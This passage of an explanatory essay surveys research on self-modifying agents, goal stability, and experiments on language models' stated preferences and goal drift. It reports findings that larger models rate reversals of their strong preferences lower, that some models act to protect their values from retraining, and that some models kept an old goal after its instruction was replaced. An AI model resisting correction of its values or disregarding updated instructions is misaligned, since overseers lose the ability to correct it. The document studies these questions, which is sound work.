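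According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that a probabilistic agent would approve of a successor like itself. Proving this first requires letting an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which can also lead to paradox. One example is the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below one half." If the agent assigns it 90%, the sentence is false, so the agent should assign it a probability close to zero, but then the sentence is true.

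Paul Christiano and several colleagues at MIRI found a way for a system of probabilities to describe itself without contradiction, but no computer could carry out the full calculation, and the system is vulnerable to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox. A related tool, the reflective oracle, lets a program look up the output of any other program, including programs that consult the same oracle. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls this a sort of "prophecy". An agent with such an oracle can easily trust its successor because it can foresee everything the successor will do, but then the successor isn't smarter than the agent in the way that makes trust a problem.

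### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics and becomes less so as it thinks. We can picture it as a market in which computer programs with limited computing time buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. A bet pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 30% likely. The reasoner sets its prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. As a result, it eventually stops making mistakes that such a program could exploit.

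Such a reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the trillionth digit of π being a 7, since there are ten possible digits and it hasn't worked out which is correct. Given that it will later be more than 95% sure of a 7, the probability it assigns now is at least about 95%. It expects to change its mind only for good reasons, although it doesn't yet know what they will be.

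This trust has an exception for paradoxes, such as the sentence "my future self will assign this sentence a probability below 0.5." If the present reasoner knows that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, it considers the sentence very unlikely, because the sentence would then be false. If it knows only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't tell whether it will be below 0.5, so it assigns the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, therefore defines self-trust by what the reasoner would conclude if it knew its future beliefs only to limited precision.

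A self-modifying agent needs to trust its successor's goals as well as its beliefs. The paperclip machine might be certain that its successor will make accurate predictions and still reject it because the successor would use those predictions to make staples. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", so an agent that has to approve a rewrite soon after it starts running can't rely on the guarantees.

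### Tiling with expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues try to prove that agents which maximise expected utility can approve of themselves. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in.

In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under both causal and evidential decision theory the agent should refuse. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An updateless agent pays, so it doesn't need to bind itself beforehand.

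In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. One can easily prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any plan that involves a rewrite, there is another plan with the same outward behaviour and no rewrite. Both plans are equally good if the world responds only to behaviour, an assumption that excludes cases like that of the villain who scans the agent's utility function. Demski and colleagues find the proof unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen every future action never has to trust a later decision.

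Another version chooses one response at a time and treats its other responses as uncertain, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it will choose red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It may therefore choose red both times, and it would have a reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

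Their main theorem concerns this version. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule, and it still never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof requires several assumptions:

- The world treats being forced to take an action the same as choosing it.
- Each rewrite changes the agent's response to only one situation.
- The agent doesn't face coordination problems like the one with the buttons.
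- The agent's estimate of how well it will choose later is at least as high as it would be if it could already compare all the options.

The last assumption is strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the requirement of Vingean reflection. They also expect some limit on rewrites to remain even in better theorems. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because most of the consequences would always be still to come.

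The theorem allows the agent to accept a rewrite that it considers exactly as good as staying the same, so it supports reflective consistency but not stability.

### Research since 2025

Few people work on tiling. When Demski wrote *Seeking Collaborators*, he knew of nobody else who had worked on it in the past and still did. He also wrote that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results looked strong enough and required solutions that were less suspicious.

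In January 2026, he reported on the project in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. Four people had joined him in spring 2025, and he had published a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he considered an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated rewrites as a special class of actions that always work as intended. *Communication & Trust* assumes that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, with a probability the agent estimates. This better describes a machine that could damage its own circuits during an ordinary task, such as moving a crate.

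Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. In *Abram Demski*, a page describing the projects he offers to supervise in the MATS research training programme, he proposes to model two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. He wants to know when the first should trust the second. An answer would apply both to people deciding whether to rely on an AI and to an agent deciding whether to hand over to a successor.

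Some researchers still favor proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth reconsidering programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification must come with a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing.

A self-modifying machine can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem if the program that checks its proofs stays the same. Suppose the machine may rewrite anything except this checker, which accepts only rewrites that are proved safe in a formal system T. The designers can use a stronger system than T to show that any rewrite the checker accepts is safe, so the machine never has to prove that T is sound. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle again if the machine tries to replace the checker.

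A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* similarly suggested that researchers could assume a fixed top level in the learning algorithm and let everything below it improve. Demski was more pessimistic, replying that if nobody understands the algorithms that develop below the fixed level, nobody can rule out that they include agents with their own views about self-improvement.

### How errors accumulate

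Even if the planned successor deserves the agent's trust, a copying fault, a mistaken assumption or a bug in the upgrade could produce one with a different goal. Suppose each rewrite has the same small, independent chance of corrupting the goal, and nothing repairs the damage. The chance that the goal survives then shrinks by the same proportion at every rewrite, as performance did for the agent that lost 1% each time.

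| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Goal intact after 100 rewrites | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through a billion rewrites, an agent would need to keep the risk of losing it to about 1 in 100 billion per rewrite. It could also rewrite itself less often, for example by installing many small improvements together, if that didn't raise the risk per rewrite too much.

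But an agent may knowingly accept these risks. Suppose each rewrite raises the paperclip machine's output by 2% and has a 1% chance of replacing its goal, after which it makes no paperclips. Each rewrite multiplies its expected output by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so a machine that maximises expected paperclips will accept it. After 100 rewrites, its expected output is about 2.65 times the starting level, but there is a 63% chance that it has lost its goal, even though each decision to rewrite was correct by the standard of that goal.

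### Small mistakes and long delays

Tětek and colleagues, whose imperfect agents can get exponentially worse as they modify themselves, calculated how bad the decline can be. They assume that an agent's policy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε, in expected discounted utility from the start. Utilities and the discount factor γ work as in the chess example. Compared with going back to its original policy at step *t*, the agent's average loss from then on can be as large as the smaller of

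ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

The second number is the highest possible total utility, so no agent can lose more than that. Suppose γ is 0.9, which makes this maximum 10, and ε is 0.1.

| Step | Largest possible average loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10.00 |

The bound grows because the agent discounts future losses. At the start, the agent counts a loss of 6.77 at step 41 as only 6.77 × 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.1, so a successor that will fail badly at that step is still within the allowed error. The bound grows more slowly if the agent cares more about the future. With γ at 0.99 and an initial error that is also 1% of the maximum, the bound doesn't reach the maximum until step 460.

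Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that little about step 41, they have lost only 0.1 by their own standard. But designers often include a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they may care about step 41 as much as step 1. Tětek and colleagues think this second case is more likely.

Other kinds of error do not build up in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses the option it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ at 0.9, it can lose up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. If its beliefs are wrong instead, with probabilities off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65 and also stays the same. Such an agent won't install a successor that looks worse by its present values and beliefs, so it keeps its original mistake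 without adding to it. The bound grows only for agents that sometimes fail to choose the best option they can see.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that these changes don't directly affect the world or its utility, and that nobody corrects it. They also don't give it explicit knowledge of its own limitations. An agent that knew it was error-prone might be more reluctant to modify itself, but its reasoning about its errors could also be wrong.

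### Comparing copies

A digital agent can reduce the risk of losing its goal during rewrites by comparing copies of its utility function. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption during a rewrite. After every rewrite, it compares the copies and replaces any that disagrees with the other two. The goal is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same rewrite, with a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of keeping the goal through 100 rewrites rises from 37% with one copy to 97% with three. With five copies, it is 99.9% after 100 rewrites and about 91% after 10,000.

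A digital agent can store extra copies of its goal in very little space, so random damage to the stored goal need not limit how long the goal lasts. People can't protect their values this way, because they have no exact record of what they wanted ten years ago.

Copies help much less with errors that they share. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from flaws in the design of the upgrade, which would give every copy the same wrong goal. However many copies the agent keeps, its chance of keeping its goal through 100 rewrites can't be higher than 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

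The agent could also keep its first version and compare each new version with that one, rather than with the previous one, to catch slow drift. If each rewrite may differ from the previous version by 1%, a hundred rewrites could add up to a very large change. A 1% limit on the difference from the original would prevent this.

It isn't clear, however, what the agent should compare. A successor with a better model of the world will need different code even if its goal is the same, so the agent can't check it as it would check a copy of a file, and it may have no settled way to translate the old goal into the new model. Comparing behaviour has a similar problem. If the first version of the paperclip machine rejects every successor that does something it wouldn't have done, it will reject all the improvements. If it allows successors to act in ways it doesn't understand, it has to judge them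 by how they reason, as Deep Blue's programmers had to.

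## Do people and trained AI systems have fixed goals to keep?

An agent can compare copies of its goal only if the goal is stored somewhere. We assumed that the paperclip machine's designers wrote its goal into it. People keep no such record, and neither do language models, which learn to produce text through training that adjusts billions of internal numbers. The blogger nostalgebraist raised the issue in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly a person's range of abilities.

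Nostalgebraist questions the picture of an agent whose fixed goal forms a "wrapper" around its other capacities. In this picture, planning, learning and even moral reasoning serve the goal, and none of them can change it. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with this structure would protect its goal, but objects that this "does not explain why the structure would emerge in the first place". An AI might instead resemble a person who is unsure about morality and open to persuasion.

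People seem to change even their most important goals. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, gives the example of someone who devotes all her efforts to a political cause for years, then gives it up and lives for her family. He says defenders of fixed goals reply that she never had a final goal, because evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences, and different ones prevail at different times. If that is right, the arguments for goal preservation could be sound and still not apply to most people. They would apply to an AI only if its structure was more orderly than ours.

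### What training might produce

One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's question points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, changes what the system pursues without checking whether its present goal favours the change. Opryshko and colleagues had to add such a check to make their agents reject some of their own experiences.

Another participant argues that training strengthens whatever internal processes earn reward in each kind of situation, which would produce many values, each active only in some situations. For example, an assistant might learn to be brief when people ask for directions and thorough when they ask about medicines. Both habits earn reward, but the assistant is not using them to increase any single quantity. If its habits already work well, there would be little benefit in letting an overall goal that emerged later interfere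 with them, so training might never give such a goal control over everything.

### Where reflection might lead

An agent that starts without a fixed goal could still end up with one. According to one of the replies, Yudkowsky usually assumes that goals start out unstable and that self-modification or further training makes them more stable, because a stable optimiser has more influence over the future.

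An agent without a stable goal can still want one. The same reply imagines Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice wants a certain switch on, werewolf-Alice wants it off, and each flip costs $10. With 13 full moons a year, the two selves flip it 26 times and spend $260. They could agree to leave the switch on and spend the $260 on meat for the werewolf. If the werewolf prefers the meat to having the switch off, both selves gain by turning Alice into an agent with one settled set of preferences, though human-Alice might instead chain the werewolf up.

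Both selves want stability here, but each wants its own goal to be the permanent one. Alice's final preferences therefore depend on which self can bind the other, much as the impatient agent's depended on the day it learned to rewrite itself. A deal also requires each self to care what happens after the next full moon, because a werewolf that cares only about tonight has no reason to make one.

A second defence is that an agent with large effects must take actions that add up instead of undoing one another, so its actions will look more like those of an agent with a utility function. This coherence argument is weaker against preferences with gaps than against preferences that go in circles. The participant who offers it also mentions the claim that an agent without a goal function can't be reflectively stable, but calls that claim "very much not a theorem", citing satisficers, and hopes the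 claim is false.

The same participant gives a more practical reason for studying agents with stable goals. If an agent might rewrite everything about itself, theorists can say little about what it will become. This explains why the literature concentrates on agents with fixed goals, but it doesn't make them more likely to exist.

An agent with many values might also reach stability without ever having had a single goal. Suppose someone has ordinary values, such as not stealing and being kind, and has to choose between two charities. Her values don't help much, so she considers adopting utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being. But utilitarianism also applies to cases her old values covered, and it might recommend theft in some of them. She can restrict it to charity, revise it until it forbids theft, or reject it. The participant who describes this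 process thinks most systems with learned values would go through something similar. If they were rational enough, they would eventually reach a compromise among their values and act as though they had a utility function.

On this account, a system's values can grow for a long time before they settle, and its early values influence which values it adds later. The participant concludes that an AI's values could partly overlap with ours, and that partial overlap would be worth having. By contrast, an AI with a single, slightly wrong goal would not care about whatever its designers had left out.

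### Goals that change with experience

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, doubts that an intelligent system's goals would settle at all. He discussed the question with Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organisation, in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012).

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. An adaptive system starts with some goals and derives others from them, using its current beliefs. The derived goals may conflict and need not follow logically from the original ones. Wang argues that we can't assume the original goals will always dominate the system's decisions.

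For example, suppose the paperclip machine discovers that it stops whenever it runs out of wire, and so acquires the goal of keeping wire in stock. Years later, its factory switches to plastic paperclips. The machine would stop buying wire if it checked all its subgoals against its final goal. But if it has thousands of subgoals and limited computing time, it can't check them all, so it might keep buying wire.

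Muehlhauser agrees that instrumental goals will adapt, but quotes Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to preserve its final goals. He adds that knowing a capable system's final goal lets us predict what it will achieve. For example, if all a superintelligent machine ultimately wanted was to finish *Super Mario Bros* in under half an hour, we could safely bet on it succeeding.

Bostrom assumes that some goals are final and control the agent's decisions. Wang denies that an adaptive system's initial goals keep this role, so Bostrom's argument can't settle their disagreement. Muehlhauser could reply that an intelligent machine would notice its subgoals taking over and prevent it, but it would have to notice while the original goal still had enough influence to make it act. Wang also says that AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a learning agent, isn't intelligent by his definition because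 it doesn't have to work with limited resources. The theorems that favour goal preservation mostly concern similarly idealised agents.

If Wang is right, two systems with the same design and the same initial goals could come to want very different things. He therefore expects a friendly AI to be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design", and compares designing a safe AI to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He doesn't think education could guarantee safety either. One reader accepted the comparison with children but argued that people are bad enough at raising children that it would be irresponsible to try to raise an AI, whose drives and physical limits we understand less well.

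### Goals that depend on beliefs

Totschnig accepts that a final goal may control an agent's decisions, but argues that learning about the world can change that goal. He calls the opposing view the finality argument. One version is that an agent that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the original one. Another is that the agent would need a higher goal to justify the change, and by definition no goal is higher than the final one.

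His first objection is that a goal's meaning can be unclear. Suppose a machine turns all the world's paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. Whether the objects it makes are still paperclips when nothing is left for them to hold together depends on difficult questions about what determines a word's meaning. Nobody can predict how a far more intelligent agent would answer those questions.

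More precise instructions wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose we told the machine to make objects of a certain length in metres. Scientists define a metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and this definition relies on theories about light and time that could turn out to be mistaken. Totschnig compares this situation to receiving an old instruction that mentions phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. We would have to decide whether to follow what the writers meant or what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

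De Blanc's corridor agent faced the same difficulty when it discovered a fifth cell. A fixed rule for translating the goal would keep such an agent's preferences static, but the agent's actions might surprise its designers just as much. Totschnig argues that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is choosing its own goal "for all practical purposes", because the designers lose control of the outcome either way.

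His second objection is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will. Whichever source is correct, Totschnig expects an AI to change its original goal once it finds values there.

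He considers this argument incontrovertible, but like Müller and Cannon's, it assumes that an agent's conclusions about what is worthwhile affect what it pursues. The argument is more convincing for an AI that forms its goals as people do, by asking what is worth doing, than for one that chooses actions with a separate utility function.

Totschnig criticises believers in fixed goals for picturing future AI as a more powerful version of today's programs, which carry out one task without learning about anything else. The Ethics Blog (2022) welcomes this criticism but suggests that Totschnig is also projecting, since his self-critical AI looks a lot like an idealised human being. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* takes a computer scientist's point of view and identifies a conceptual gap in the debate, between a fixed quantity that a program can measure and the more abstract things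 people call goals.

### Goals that become simpler

According to another argument, an agent's goals will become simpler and more systematic as it becomes more intelligent. Learning a general theory lets an agent organise many separate facts. Organising its goals has similar advantages, because an agent with hundreds of unrelated aims will often face conflicts between them and cases that none of them covers. Beliefs and goals may also be hard to separate, since wanting something as a means to an end is much like believing that it would help achieve that end.

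A shorter description of a goal doesn't always mean a different goal. Suppose a machine's goal is a list of 1,000 approved paperclip designs. It then discovers that these are exactly the designs that hold ten sheets without tearing them, so it replaces the list with that rule. The rule takes far less memory, but the machine still approves the same designs.

The goal would change if the rule matched only 999 of the designs and the machine dropped the last one to keep the rule simple. An agent that judges by its present goal would normally keep the exception, and would drop it only if storing it took more resources than it was worth, as with the clause about gold paperclips. An intelligent agent's reasons to preserve its goals therefore limit how far it would simplify them. These reasons are weaker when the old goal no longer makes sense, because no exact version of it is left to preserve.

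These views predict different outcomes for machines that start with the same goal but gain different experience, and for machines that start with different goals but gain the same experience.

| View | Same first goal, different experience | Different first goals, same experience |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed final goals | They keep the same final goal but acquire different subgoals | They keep different final goals |
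| Stability through reflection | They may settle on different goals and then keep them | They may settle on different goals and then keep them |
| Wang | Their goals may grow apart | Their first goals need not dominate for long |
| Totschnig | Each may revise the goal as its understanding changes | Each may drop its first goal if it judges that goal invalid |
| Simplification | Each organises its goals under simpler principles | Some goals may become more alike when both machines simplify them |

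### The preferences that language models state

Experiments on language models provide only indirect evidence about these predictions, because they don't let an agent choose what to do with its own code. Researchers have instead asked models what they prefer, or given them a goal and checked whether they followed it.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the answers of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference.

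Because a model may answer the same question differently at different times, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

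These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also answered more decisively and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

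Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the answers aren't random. But a consistent ranking is weaker than a goal that controls behaviour, and even the largest models often didn't choose their highest-ranked option when they could answer freely.

The questions also make it hard to detect incomplete preferences. A model must answer "A" or "B" even if it doesn't rank the two outcomes, and an even split between the answers could mean either indifference or a preferential gap. To tell which, the researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the split changed, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the extra dollar. Larger models are more decisive, so they split evenly less often, but their remaining even splits could still mean either.

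A model's answers can also depend on how someone asks. The researchers calculated from many separate choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, and they treat the pattern in its choices as its real values. The conflict could equally mean that the model has no single set of values that it applies in both cases.

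The models' utilities became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on much of the same text. That fits Wang's view that experience shapes a system's values, but the models also have similar designs, so the result doesn't separate the effect of training text from the effect of design.

In another test, models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and larger models' answers fitted such curves better than smaller models' did. If a model gave the same answers in a new conversation two years later, its preferences between two fixed dates could reverse, like those of the impatient agent. But the models learned from human writing, and people also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the answers may reflect how people talk about money. The results exclude models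 whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

### Asking models about a change in their values

Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models rate a future in which their own preferences have changed. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked, described a future in which the model reversed that ranking, and measured the utility the model gave to that future.

Suppose a model slightly prefers a parrot to a hamster and strongly prefers peace to war. The test compares its rating of a future in which it prefers the hamster with its rating of one in which it prefers war. The researchers' corrigibility score is the correlation between the strength of a preference and the model's rating of a future in which that preference is reversed. A lower score means that the model is more averse to reversing its strong preferences than its weak ones. The researchers found that the score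 fell as models became larger.

Goal preservation predicts this pattern, since an agent loses more by its present standards when a stronger preference reverses. A less interesting explanation is that a future in which an AI prefers war sounds worse than one in which it prefers hamsters, and a model could rate the first lower for that reason alone, without considering what its changed self would do.

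The two explanations would predict different ratings if the description said that the model would be switched off immediately after the change. On the instrumental argument, an agent objects to a new goal because its later self will pursue that goal, so most of the objection should disappear. If the model still rated the reversal just as low, it would be responding to something else, such as the wording or a wish to keep its values for their own sake.

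The score also doesn't measure how much a model would give up to prevent a change. A model could rate serious reversals below minor ones and still prefer both to a small loss of something else. The researchers say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

Other researchers have found that some models act to protect their values from retraining. But Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's stated values by training it to match a simulated assembly of citizens. This reduced its political bias, including in situations that the training had not covered. The model had no control over its training, so we can't infer what it would have done with that control. But the result shows that a system can give stable answers without an effective way to keep its values stable.

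### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether models keep pursuing a goal through a long task. They placed four models in a simulated investment firm, with tools for buying and selling shares. In the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before anything else, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The two goals were incompatible in the simulation, so the model's purchases showed which one it was following.

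The researchers then pressured the model towards the other goal with messages such as emails from unhappy investors and news of successful competitors. None of the messages included an instruction to change goals. They calculated a drift score by comparing the model's investments with and without this pressure. For example, if the model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2.

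The models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when prompted simply to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when prompted to minimise emissions. They therefore drifted in both directions, but more easily from profits towards lower emissions. A stronger prompt, with the assigned goal described as the model's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift for every model. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

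Another experiment comes close to Wang's prediction that subgoals can take over. The researchers told the model to pursue one goal temporarily, as a means to the other, and to switch back once it had met a target. For example, it might first build up the fund through profitable investments and then use the money to reduce emissions. Drift increased with the length of the first phase. They also found that models became more likely to continue existing patterns as their input grew longer. A subgoal can therefore persist even if the model never comes to value it for its own sake.

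Newer models did much better in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with models released up to late 2025. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, every model kept to its goal for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models a harder task, which was to take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The newer model could see the original goal and the full record up to that point.

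| What came before | Models that reliably followed the assigned goal | What other models did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but 30 steps of pressure followed | All except GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini drifted |
| 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift |
| A 32-step temporary goal, then 10 steps of drift by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 | Most put new money in the right shares but kept the old ones |
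| 15 steps of the model's own work towards the opposite goal | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning continued with the old goal |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before acting generally resisted inherited drift better than those that didn't, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the correct goal and then failed to pursue it well. A separate test put contradictory goals in the system prompt and a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than most models in that test, yet it also inherited drift. Whether a model obeys the right instruction at the start is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep following it.

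Some of the apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the requirement to use the whole budget included shares it already held. The main experiments used only ten random variations of the simulation, and results often differed between them. In a second simulation, where a model decided the order in which hospital patients saw a doctor, the effect of inherited drift depended heavily on the setting.

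These experiments measure how closely a model keeps to a goal assigned in a prompt. The greater drift towards lower emissions suggests that a model that abandons this goal may be acting on values from its training. Menon and colleagues also warn that a model that resists drift more strongly may be harder to correct.

In the last row of the table, two models went on maximising profits after the researchers replaced that instruction, without announcing the change, with one to minimise emissions. This could be goal preservation, but the researchers suggest that the models either didn't notice the new instruction or chose to disregard it because of what they had done before. Qwen3-235B also continued GPT-4o-mini's unsuitable investments, which had never matched Qwen's own instructions. A tendency to protect its own goal would not explain that, but a tendency to continue whatever is already in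 the record would explain both results.
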